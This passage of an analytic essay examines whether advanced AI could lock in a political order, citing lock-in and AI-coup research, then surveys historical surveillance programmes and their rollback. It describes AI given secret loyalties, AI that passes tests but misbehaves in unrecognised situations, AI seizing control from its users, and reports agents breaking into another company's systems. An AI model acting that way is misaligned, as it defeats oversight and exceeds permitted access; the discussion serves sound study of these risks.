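No government has come close to that standard. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) is the most detailed argument that advanced AI could make a political order last almost indefinitely. It identifies four things that have ended or changed past regimes, and explains why each might no longer do so.

| Source of change | Example | Why it might stop working |
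|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Defeat in war ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | The Soviet Union and China changed course after Stalin and Mao died | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
| Technological and social change | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Major inventions might run out, and a dominant group could control new ones |
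| Internal revolt | Soldiers join a coup, or stand aside and let it succeed | AI systems could replace soldiers and police |

Foreign countries can also destabilise a regime without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

The evidence about ageing is mixed. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

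Both findings could be right, because a dictator who falls to a coup at 50 gains nothing from a cure for old age. Suppose that each year a dictator has a constant 8 per cent chance of losing power to coups, revolts or wars, and a constant 2 per cent chance of dying of old age. He would rule for ten years on average. A cure for ageing would add only two and a half years, while an end to coups, revolts and wars would extend his average rule to 50 years. If both happened, nothing in this example would remove him. Past regimes are therefore a poor guide to how long a regime could last if it blocked several sources of change at once.

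### How advanced AI could remove these limits

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years if AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and if most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. They don't assume superintelligence, and they allow that making the AI stable enough might take some time after it is invented.

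To become permanent, a system of control would first have to preserve its founders' aims. Written constitutions do this badly, because they don't record what their drafters would have thought about inventions the drafters never imagined. A stored AI system that had discussed thousands of hard cases with the founders could answer new questions. A digital copy of a founder's brain could do the same, if anyone learns to make one.

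Computers can protect stored information by keeping several copies and using the version that most of them share. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a particular error, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 per cent. A fire or earthquake could destroy all the copies in one building, so the institution would keep copies around the world and replace any it lost.

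Carrying out the institution's aims is harder. Every government now relies on people who have desires of their own, but designers might be able to build AI systems whose only goal is the institution's. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. They argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. AI of roughly human ability would be enough for it, and without competitors it could use very slow and expensive checks. A system enforcing a weapons ban would also not have to judge every borderline case exactly as its founders would have, as long as it stopped flagrant violations.

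An AI system that started out loyal could change as it learned about the world. To guard against this, the institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, give each a different summary of the facts, and see whether they agreed. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. If some argument kept changing the systems' goals, a sufficiently cautious institution could stop them from encountering it, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, partly because such stability is compatible with complete stagnation.

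Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. It would need enough surveillance to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power of similar strength, or escaping into space and building one there. In the extreme case, it could assign one AI system to watch each person, though Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

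Finnveden and colleagues expect even constant surveillance of everyone to become affordable eventually, but it would have been far too expensive when they wrote. They cite a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for renting eight chips that together may do as much computing as a human brain. At that price, watching one person constantly would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion, several times world GDP. Computing would have to become about 630 times cheaper to match the $140 a head that Bostrom suggested for his Panopticon. Finnveden and colleagues cite past price falls of 6 to 300 times per decade, and at those rates it would take 11 to 36 years to reach Bostrom's figure.

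### What the argument does not claim

*AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about what would be possible. Finnveden and colleagues do not estimate how likely anyone is to build such an institution, and they accept that perhaps almost nobody would want one that its founders could never change. They also do not claim that it would have to be a tyranny, since an institution could prevent armed revolt and still let people change its policies by voting.

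They are fairly sure that a dominant institution could preserve information and defend itself, but less sure that AI systems would obey and keep the same goals. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. Their more cautious claim is that the probability of this is at least 20 per cent.

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in in terms of probability. They imagine an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. A feature of the future becomes locked in when its long-term outcome was uncertain beforehand and that observer would now expect a much narrower range of outcomes. The philosopher Toby Ord instead asks whether key aspects of the future have become almost impossible to change. If citizens had the legal right to abolish a surveillance system but were almost certain never to use it, Ord might say they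 were still free to change the system, while Finnveden and colleagues would count it as locked in.

### What a containment institution would remove

A strong containment institution would weaken three of the four forces that have ended past regimes, even if its founders did not want to rule anyone. Universal monitoring makes revolt harder, global reach leaves no outside rivals, and the power to suppress dangerous inventions could also be used against inventions that might threaten those in charge. The strength of each effect depends on the institution's design.

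Monitoring is particularly effective against organised plots. If the monitors had a 1 per cent chance of noticing each member of a 500-person conspiracy, the chance that they would notice nobody would be less than 1 per cent. But governments also fall when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, and cameras alone can't make soldiers obey. Bostrom's Panopticon would also need about 32 million monitoring staff to cover the world day and night, assuming one officer on duty for every 1,000 people, as in the earlier costing. A government could not count on all of them to side against their own neighbours. Narrow monitoring, such as inspecting only laboratories, would do much less to keep a government in power because it would not detect plans for a general strike.

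An institution can operate worldwide and still face rival powers. The IAEA works almost everywhere, but it has no army, and the countries it inspects can defy it. If an institution could not compel the strongest states to comply, one of them might build the forbidden weapon, but if it had that power, no outside power would be able to restrain it.

Member states could reduce this problem by keeping their own armies and lending them to the institution for particular operations. They could then refuse to help if the institution abused its power, though they could also refuse when the danger was real. Countries that ran their own economies would also continue to differ in wealth and freedom, so people living under a bad government could still see that others were better off.

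Control of a technology can depend on isolation, as it did in Japan. The country almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was largely cut off from the world. Finnveden and colleagues note that the arrival of an American fleet in 1853 gave the government reason to rearm. A worldwide institution would face no outside military threat, so its ban could last much longer, whether or not the ban was wise.

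The power to ban weapons would not stop most of the inventions that change societies, such as the printing press. People can also change their minds about slavery or women's rights without any new machine. The argument that control could become permanent is much stronger if officials can restrict general-purpose technologies. AI could help to design a pathogen, and encryption could hide the plan, but dissidents might need both. An institution responsible for keeping these technologies from dangerous people would have a respectable justification for denying them to its opponents as well.

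Suppressing technology could also weaken the institution, because its own AI might be unable to monitor more capable systems. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution might have to stay at the frontier of AI or ban any AI more advanced than its own.

A containment institution staffed by people could still change from within, because directors would retire, their successors might have different views, and staff could disobey orders. If loyal AI systems took over the monitoring and policing, they would close off most of the remaining routes to change. Handing enforcement to AI could therefore do more to make the system permanent than adding cameras would.

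A system of control could become permanent gradually. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant group could first secure its position for a few decades, then use that time to develop better technology and extend its security to centuries. Some of the costs are largely fixed, including the cost of enforcing international agreements centrally. A containment institution would already have paid that cost to control dangerous technologies, so a later leader might be able to make the system much more stable at little extra cost.

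### Caplan's estimate

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in a book on global catastrophes edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, Caplan (2008) considers whether a totalitarian government could take over the world and last. He begins with the totalitarian governments that killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, in countries such as Russia, Germany and China. Caplan argues that these governments needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants.

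The main totalitarian regimes were fairly short-lived. In a preview of the chapter on Econlib (2005), Caplan noted that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao's. He asked whether totalitarianism was bound to be brief or had merely been unlucky. Econlib's later *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* includes a reader's summary of his answer, which is that such regimes could last indefinitely, or at least much longer, if later rulers were as ruthless as the founders. On this view, Soviet communism collapsed because Stalin's successors lost their nerve.

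If that is correct, automated enforcement is especially worrying, because a hesitant ruler could leave it running. But a ruler who doubted the system might order the machines to stop. To prevent this, the founders would have to build machines that obeyed the original rules instead of the current ruler, which would leave later rulers with less power.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He called this his unconditional probability and said it involved a good deal of guesswork. When he quoted the passage on Econlib (2008), he also said that nobody should lose sleep over it. If the risk is spread evenly over the thousand years, it is about 0.26 per cent for the next 50. But if advanced AI is the main thing that makes such a government possible, the risk is probably concentrated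 in the period when AI first becomes able to run a state, and an even spread would understate the risk in that period.

The estimate also includes futures in which the world never unites. Suppose the chance of a world government in the next thousand years were 20 per cent, and a totalitarian one could arise only in that case. A 5 per cent overall risk would then imply a 25 per cent risk once the world had united. If unification were certain, the implied risk would be 5 per cent. Someone deciding whether to create a world authority needs to know the risk given unification, which depends heavily on how likely unification is and what kind of government results.

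Caplan was particularly worried that exaggerated fears of doomsday could persuade countries to form a world government, which might then become totalitarian. He argued that people often underrate doing nothing, because few problems have turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed at the time. His example was poverty, which many countries escaped through gradual growth while others starved after waging "total war" on it. But countries can recover from bad economic policies, and often have successful neighbours to copy, whereas the world could not recover from a black ball. His example is therefore a better argument against acting on exaggerated fears than against acting on well-founded ones.

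### Seizing the system

People with no mandate to run a containment institution could also take it over. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a country. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate, but a leader with AI systems that obeyed only him would need far fewer people.

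Davidson and colleagues describe two further dangers. The first is that someone who helped to build the AI could give it a secret loyalty, so that systems apparently serving the state would follow that person's orders at a critical moment. Many branches of government might rely on copies of the same model, so one hidden instruction could affect all of them. The second is that a few people could have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

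Containment could increase the danger of exclusive access. For example, confining the most capable AI to one government project would keep it from legislators, courts and journalists, who might otherwise use it to detect a coup. If a containment institution also held surveillance data on everyone, plotters with access to the data could identify likely opponents before they organised.

Surveillance could also protect against coups. The same software that finds dissidents could find officers planning to overthrow an elected government, or terrorists preparing to release a pathogen. Better lie detection could help an honest government vet its guards, or help a dictator purge disloyal ones. This protection fails if the plotters control the surveillance system, since they could set it to ignore them.

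A coup would not create lock-in by itself, because the new ruler would still face foreign powers, rebels and old age. A global containment system would give that ruler ready-made tools against foreign powers and rebels.

An AI with aims of its own could also take control from the people who used it to seize power. One reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued on the forum LessWrong that plotters would have to give AI systems a great deal of power and could not easily use people to keep those systems under control.

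### Why control might not last

The unreliability of AI is also a problem for the argument that AI would make a regime permanent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone at the company intending it, and a regime meant to last a million years would need vastly more reliable systems. Testing helps, but an AI might pass every test and misbehave only when it recognised a situation that its testers could not reproduce. Finnveden and colleagues suggest examining an AI's internal workings as well as its behaviour. They think this could eventually work well if an institution designed its AI systems to be examined this way and spent enough on the effort.

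They add that disobedient AI would probably not restore ordinary politics. If people built many powerful AI systems without learning to control them, those systems would likely end up in power. So this objection weakens the case that human rulers could make themselves permanent, but it gives little reason to think their subjects would be better off.

Goals could drift even if every system tried to obey them. For example, "prevent weapons of mass destruction" might come to cover inventions unknown when it was written, and each new interpretation could become the starting point for the next. Fresh copies of the original AI would help detect this drift, but they would need to learn about the new inventions before they could judge, and what they learned might change them too. A majority vote among the copies corrects random errors but does not help if a persuasive argument misleads all of them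 in the same way.

A very centralised institution might be easier to bring down than a less centralised one. Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about military threats concerns cybersecurity. An attack on one government's computers today leaves other governments working, but a flaw in software that ran the whole world might affect everything at once.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued that this could be the most important century in history because AI might permanently set the course of civilisation. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument. He calls his earlier treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident in it.

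Karnofsky expects technology to remove several sources of change, including ageing, natural disasters and the difficulty of monitoring a large society. He is much less sure that it will remove competition between societies, because a government with complete control at home could still be attacked from outside. A critique on Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, emphasised this point. Competition might end if the first country to develop advanced AI gained a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress, if the great powers agreed to divide up space, or if settlements in space proved much easier to defend than to attack.

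Even if competition continued, the long-term result might be predictable. Karnofsky suggests that the most aggressive and hardest-working societies could gradually take over, and their members might do little except compete for resources. People might be as unable to escape this future as one chosen by a ruler. Karnofsky contrasts it with a world of real freedom and unpredictability, which people might have to protect deliberately.

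Karnofsky and Finnveden et al. both argue that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society that remains open to change can still lock itself in later, while one that has locked itself in can't easily reopen. If the chance of entering a permanent state were 0.1 per cent every year, the cumulative chance would be 63 per cent after 1,000 years and more than 99 per cent after 5,000.

These figures assume that the annual chance stays the same. If it started at 0.1 per cent and halved every century, the total chance would never exceed about 18 per cent, however long civilisation lasted. Finnveden and colleagues would reply that a world where harmful lock-in had become permanently unlikely would already have locked in its own openness. That is reasonable under their definition, but it makes lock-in almost inevitable and counts some very good futures as lock-in. The likelihood of some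 lock-in is therefore weak evidence about whether a permanent dictatorship is likely.

### Lock-in that might be good

A lasting ban on a weapon that could destroy civilisation is an obvious candidate for good lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues list such a ban among the goals AI could preserve, and note that many groups would agree never to let some catastrophes happen. Karnofsky suggests protections for human rights as another candidate. Some stability may also be necessary to prevent bad lock-in, because a society that could change anything could vote to give one family power forever.

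A weapons ban needs someone to enforce it. The ban could be permanent while its enforcers were replaceable, just as a law against murder can outlast many police chiefs. But if replacing the enforcers left a gap of even a few weeks in which someone could build the weapon, people would have a strong reason never to replace them. The more dangerous the weapon, the more easily the enforcers could argue that removing them was too risky.

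AI could make treaties more durable by enforcing them without favouring any government that signed. For example, two countries might build their automated armies so that neither army could attack the other, which could remove a major cause of war. But AI enforcement could also bind both countries to a treaty they had come to regret, such as a ban on all research with dangerous germs when they needed a vaccine for a new natural disease.

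Finnveden and colleagues suggest institutions that resist all change except through a few processes that people have endorsed in advance, such as democratic votes or careful moral reflection. A weapons ban of this kind could survive coups, bribery and the death of its founders, but voters could still amend it. That would make it less secure than an absolute ban, since a frightened or deceived majority might repeal it.

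## Do states give surveillance powers back?

States sometimes give surveillance powers back, but seldom because the officials who hold them decide they no longer need them. The best-documented reversals followed a scandal, the fall of a government or the end of an emergency. Without such an event, legislators have tended to renew the powers and add new uses.

### Section 702 and its expiry dates

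Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is a good recent test, because Congress gave it an expiry date and in June 2026 let that date pass. It allowed intelligence agencies to collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved general procedures once a year, and the agencies chose the targets themselves. If a target wrote to an American, the agencies collected that conversation too, and the FBI could later search for the American's messages without a warrant.

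Section 702 of FISA grew out of surveillance that began without Congress's approval. After 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush's administration intercepted international communications when it believed that one party belonged to a terrorist group. It bypassed FISA because it considered the law too burdensome, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The programme became public in 2005, and by May 2007 the FISA court was insisting on approving each target separately. When the administration complained of an "intelligence gap", Congress responded with a temporary law that August and with Section 702 in July 2008. Section 702 was broader than the terrorism programme it replaced because it covered foreign intelligence in general.

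Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012 and again in January 2018. In December 2023 it extended the section by four months through the annual defence bill. *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, describes how the Senate passed the next renewal shortly after the midnight deadline in April 2024. That renewal was for two years.

The 2024 renewal allowed the programme to be used against the international drug trade, and the court approved the first drug-related collection in April 2025. The renewal also widened the range of businesses that the government could compel to help, adding many that merely have access to equipment carrying other people's messages. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the range was "dizzying". But the renewal also banned one controversial type of collection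 and largely stopped the FBI from searching the data just to find evidence of ordinary crimes.

Those limits followed years of violations. From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers found more and more improper FBI searches, many by staff who misunderstood the rules. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article, puts the number at more than 278,000 in the early 2020s. Some were large batches, including one in which an analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The department's lawyers later found that only eight of the donors had sufficient ties to foreign influence operations.

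The FBI now makes far fewer searches for Americans, but the collection has kept growing. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) counted 89,138 targets in 2013. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) gives the latest figures.

| Year | Foreign targets | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 246,073 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 268,590 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 291,824 | 5,518 |
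| 2025 | 349,823 | 7,413 |

ODNI called the last change in the right-hand column a slight increase, although it was 34 per cent. The fall since 2022 is still very large, and ODNI attributes it mainly to tighter controls and more cautious staff. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) does not analyse the reasons for the fall, but credits reforms such as prior approval and written justifications with improving compliance with the search rules. Several officials worried that FBI staff had become too cautious and might miss threats.

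Accountability came mainly through new procedures. Since 2023, the FBI has had escalating penalties for employees who repeatedly break the search rules through negligence, and it refers reckless or deliberate violations to its inspectors. The Inspector General found that widespread violations had apparently stopped but would not conclude from one year's data that the problem was over. The FBI's own auditing office had more than a dozen vacancies, and in March 2025 its staff learned that the office would lose its independence and be merged into another division.

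In March 2026 the court reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts access Americans' messages without the required approvals and records. If analysts used such filters without recording the searches, the falling totals above undercount them. The court still authorised another year of collection. The government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary but had published neither by late October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Congress was therefore debating renewal without a public account of the most recent violations.

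### What happened when the law expired

Congress did not agree on reform in the spring of 2026. Some members of both parties wanted to require the FBI to get a warrant before searching for an American's messages. Intelligence officials said this would endanger national security. In April, Republican defections defeated a five-year extension and an 18-month extension. Congress then passed a ten-day extension and a 45-day extension, as KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports. The House also approved a three-year renewal with some new limits, but attached it to a ban on a government digital currency, and the Senate refused to take it up.

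On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law expired the next day. The vote was partly about who would use the power, because Democrats had refused to support the extension while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was temporarily in charge of the intelligence agencies.

The surveillance continued despite the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the law's transition rules, court orders already in force last until they expire, and companies must keep obeying them. The Brennan Center calculates that the court's latest approval runs until 17 March 2027. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, Jay Clayton, by then Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of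 communications collected. He still wanted a prompt renewal in case companies stopped cooperating.

Lawmakers lost their sense of urgency with collection continuing, and Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found them in no rush a month after the deadline. By November some were trying to add a renewal to the defence bill before a new Democratic majority, which was more likely to demand reforms, took over the House. Baratta (2026) describes this effort in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. More than two dozen civil liberties groups opposed it because members would get no separate vote on a warrant requirement. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

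If Congress does nothing, from March the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Applying for nearly 350,000 orders would be impractical, so the programme would shrink a great deal. But in June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. That could return the programme to presidential authority, under which it started in 2001.

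Reformers have used the expiry dates as bargaining power to restrict searches, but they have not yet ended the programme. A law's expiry date is a weak test of whether a government will give up a power if the surveillance can continue for another nine months after that date.

### Contact tracing and health codes

Singapore launched the contact-tracing app TraceTogether in March 2020. Phones running the app exchanged Bluetooth signals, creating records that health officials could use to find people who had been near someone with Covid-19. In June 2020, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible, promised that the data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when nearly 80 per cent of residents had joined, the government told Parliament that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case.

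The police needed no new law to get this access, because the existing Criminal Procedure Code let them demand almost any data they needed and applied to the new database from the day the government created it. A promise about a system's purpose therefore meant little without a law against other uses. Parliament passed such a law in February 2021. It limited police use of the data to investigating seven categories of serious crime and punished other uses with up to two years in prison. Balakrishnan accepted responsibility for the mistake and stayed in the cabinet.

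China's health codes were more powerful because they controlled movement. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and anyone with a red code could be refused entry to a train or forced into quarantine. In April 2022, several small banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings. When depositors travelled in June to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money, many found that their codes had turned red although they had no known exposure to the virus.

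The city's disciplinary authorities found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. They punished five officials, and the most senior, Feng Xianbin, lost his party post. Accountability was quicker and more personal than after the FBI's searches. But the Communist Party was investigating its own officials and had a strong interest in keeping the public's trust in the codes. The punishments did little to protect the right to protest. In July, men in plain clothes attacked depositors outside a bank in Zhengzhou while police stood nearby.

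Both systems largely ended with the emergency. Singapore shut down TraceTogether in February 2023 and said it had deleted the data, except for records from the murder case. China abandoned most of its Covid controls in December 2022, after protests and a surge of infections, and switched off its national travel-tracking app. In March 2023, the city of Wuxi said it had destroyed more than a billion pieces of personal data. Outsiders cannot easily confirm such deletions, but the codes no longer controlled daily life.

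The original reason for pandemic surveillance goes away when the pandemic ends, or at least when people stop treating it as an emergency. Officials watching for people making a dangerous technology would always have their original reason to keep watching, because the technology can't be uninvented.

### The Church Committee

The United States gave up a good deal of domestic surveillance in the 1970s. The first major breach in the secrecy came in March 1971, when activists burgled a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed stolen files to newspapers and members of Congress. The files helped to expose COINTELPRO, an FBI programme to spy on and disrupt political groups. J. Edgar Hoover, who had run the bureau and its predecessor since 1924, ended the programme weeks after the burglary. In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the CIA had spied on Americans inside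 the United States.

After investigating for more than a year, a Senate committee under Frank Church found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters, that the National Security Agency had obtained millions of private telegrams, and that the FBI had once listed 26,000 people to detain in a national emergency. Many of the people these agencies watched had done nothing except hold political views that officials disliked.

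The reforms changed the rules and reduced the number of investigations. Congress set up permanent intelligence committees, limited FBI directors to ten years, and in 1978 passed FISA, which required a court order for much surveillance of people in the United States. Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines that tied FBI investigations to evidence of crime. The bureau had about 21,000 open domestic security investigations in mid-1973 and about 600 in September 1976.

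Several unusual circumstances coincided. Watergate had forced President Nixon to resign and discredited claims that the presidency could police itself. The opposition controlled Congress and had just won a large election victory. Hoover, who had intimidated politicians for decades, was dead. The committee could obtain the agencies' own documents, so officials could not dismiss the accusations as rumour.

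Few people were punished. In 1980 a jury convicted two former FBI officials, Mark Felt and Edward Miller, of authorising illegal break-ins, and President Reagan pardoned them a few months later. Some of the reforms did not last. Later attorneys general loosened Levi's guidelines, which they could do without Congress, and the Bush administration bypassed FISA 23 years after it became law. The committees and the court survived, and both were involved in the fight over Section 702.

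### The end of the Stasi

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, is the clearest example of a surveillance institution that disappeared completely. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers in a country of 16 million. It had extensive information about public discontent but could not stop it.

The Soviet Union had used troops to save the East German government in 1953, but the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev would not do so again. Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out. On 9 October 1989, some 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the police and soldiers assembled nearby did not fire. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

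Even then the government tried to keep a version of the Stasi, renaming the ministry in November and planning a smaller successor. On 4 December, citizens in Erfurt occupied the local headquarters because they had seen smoke and suspected that officers were burning files. People in other cities did the same. The government dropped its plan for a successor in January 1990, and three days later protesters stormed the Berlin headquarters. Germany reunified that October, and a law of 1991 let people read their own files.

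The Stasi ended because the state it protected was collapsing and a richer neighbour was ready to absorb the country. Ordinary people also entered its buildings, which preserved most of the files and made a quiet revival much harder. The foreign espionage branch, however, got permission to dissolve itself and destroyed most of its records. German courts convicted Erich Mielke, the Stasi's long-serving head, in 1993, but for murdering two policemen in 1931 rather than for his work at the Stasi.

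### What surveillance leaves behind

Abolishing a surveillance institution doesn't undo all of its effects. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares East German counties that had many Stasi informers with counties that had few. The informers it counts made up about 0.4 per cent of the population in an average county. Because the Stasi may have recruited more people in places that were already unusual, the paper concentrates on neighbouring counties on opposite sides of an administrative border. These counties were otherwise similar but answered to different regional Stasi offices, some of which recruited more heavily.

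After reunification, people in the East German counties that the Stasi had watched more heavily trusted others and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. The study design is persuasive, but it compares more surveillance with less, since every East German county had some. The Stasi's regional offices may also have differed in ways the data did not capture. And the Stasi used neighbours and colleagues as spies, which probably damages trust between people more than cameras do.

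Surveillance can also change what people do when nobody has threatened them. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use*, Jonathon Penney (2016) studied monthly visits to 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. Visits had been rising before Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. They then fell immediately by almost 30 per cent in his main model and kept declining. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same pattern.

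Penney could not tell who the readers were or why they stayed away, and interest in terrorism may have fallen for other reasons. But reading these articles was legal, and the surveillance had been going on for years before the public learned of it in June 2013. An openly announced containment system might discourage legal reading from its first day. A biologist might avoid reading about pathogens, for example, even if she needed the information to develop a vaccine.

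### Surveillance and the survival of autocracies

Facial recognition seems to help China's local governments prevent unrest. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched more than 9,000 reported incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly 3 million government purchases. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area. The places with the most unrest therefore also bought the most of it, which made it hard to measure whether the technology prevented unrest.

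The economists dealt with this problem by using the weather. People are more likely to protest on a fine day, and police purchases don't affect the weather. In places that had bought more facial recognition, good weather led to a smaller increase in unrest. The companies also gained from the government's demand for control, which helped to pay for better technology. They released about 50% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract.

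However, the data on incidents came from news reports, and a government that buys more cameras may also become better at keeping protests out of the news. Police may have changed their tactics at the same time. The result concerns local unrest over a few years and does not directly measure whether a regime survives.

Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied how Chinese counties used better information. In his theory, a ruler who can't identify his opponents has to keep the whole population fairly content, for example by spending on public services. Once surveillance identifies the opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu compared changes in counties that had introduced digital surveillance with changes over the same period in counties that had not. If security spending rose by 10 per cent in the first group and 4 per cent in the second, he would attribute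 the difference of six percentage points to surveillance.

Xu found that surveillance increased security spending and arrests of political activists, and reduced public goods. His method assumes that the places being compared would otherwise have followed similar paths. That is doubtful if officials installed the systems first where they expected trouble, though such targeting would not easily explain the reduction in public goods. If Xu is right, surveillance also harms people who never oppose the government, because the government no longer needs to keep them content.

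Evidence about whole regimes is weaker. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) found that dictatorships using more digital repression faced less protest and were less likely to fall. But a wealthy, well-organised dictatorship can afford better surveillance and may last longer for other reasons. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI* (2025) documents how Chinese authorities use AI in censorship, policing, courts and prisons. It is good evidence that AI is now used in much of the system of control, but it does not measure how much longer the system will last as a result.

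Bangladesh is a counterexample, because extensive surveillance did not keep its government in power. The Tech Global Institute's *The Digital Police State* (2025) estimates that the country spent nearly $190 million on surveillance technology in about a decade, most of it under Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina. Mass protests forced her to flee in August 2024, after army commanders decided that their soldiers would not shoot civilians to enforce a curfew. Her government had plenty of information about its opponents, but it still needed soldiers who were willing to shoot them. Much of the equipment intercepted phone communications and did not use advanced AI, so the case is weak evidence about a government whose AI could also do the soldiers' work.

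### How far the record applies to containment

Every large surveillance state so far has needed many people. The Stasi had one full-time employee for about every 180 East Germans. China has far better technology, but the political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that its system still depends heavily on people, including informers who may make up around 1 per cent of the population. Staff can leak documents, refuse orders or do the job badly. The High-tech Panopticon would have the same weakness unless software replaced most of its monitors.

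Foreign rivals mattered a great deal in East Germany, where people could watch West German television and eventually leave. They mattered much less in the United States, where the pressure for reform came from journalists, courts and an opposition that could win elections. A worldwide containment system would remove the pressure from foreign rivals. Domestic pressure could continue, but that would depend on whether elected governments kept real control of the system.

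The historical record is also a biased sample of surveillance programmes. Historians know about COINTELPRO because burglars stole the files, and about the Stasi's methods because citizens saved its files. Secret programmes that never leaked are missing from the record, whether they are still running or officials closed them long ago. Counting known cases therefore can't reliably show how often states give powers back, or how likely a new system is to last.

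None of these systems existed to contain a technology. A closer precedent is UNMOVIC, the UN body that searched Iraq for biological, chemical and missile programmes, which the Security Council dissolved in 2007. UNMOVIC had a narrow mandate and no power over ordinary Iraqis, and the Council closed it only after an invasion had removed the government it was inspecting. Council members also gave up little by closing it, because they no longer feared those weapons.

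Critics of COINTELPRO could show that the FBI had harassed peaceful people and that the country would be safe without the programme. Opponents of a containment system for easy nukes might prove equally serious abuses, but they could not show that the country would be safe without it.

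## Could a surveillance system be built to resist abuse?

Engineers can make it very hard for one corrupt official to misuse a surveillance system. Preventing misuse by the government that runs it is much harder, because a government can change the software, the staff and the law.

### Revealing only what the search needs

Structured transparency means arranging a flow of information so that each party learns only what it needs for an agreed purpose. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it. Surveillance video is much less precise, because police checking whether a suspect was in a certain street must also look at everyone else who was there.

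Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five components. To illustrate them, suppose a buyer wants the genome of a dangerous virus and orders it in small pieces from several DNA companies, none of which sees enough to be suspicious. The companies could run a joint search that identifies only customers whose combined orders cover most of a listed genome.

| Component | What it guarantees | In the DNA search |
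|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Whoever processes the data cannot read them | No company sees another company's orders |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work backwards from the answer to other data | Investigators learn the matching customer's name and nothing about other customers |
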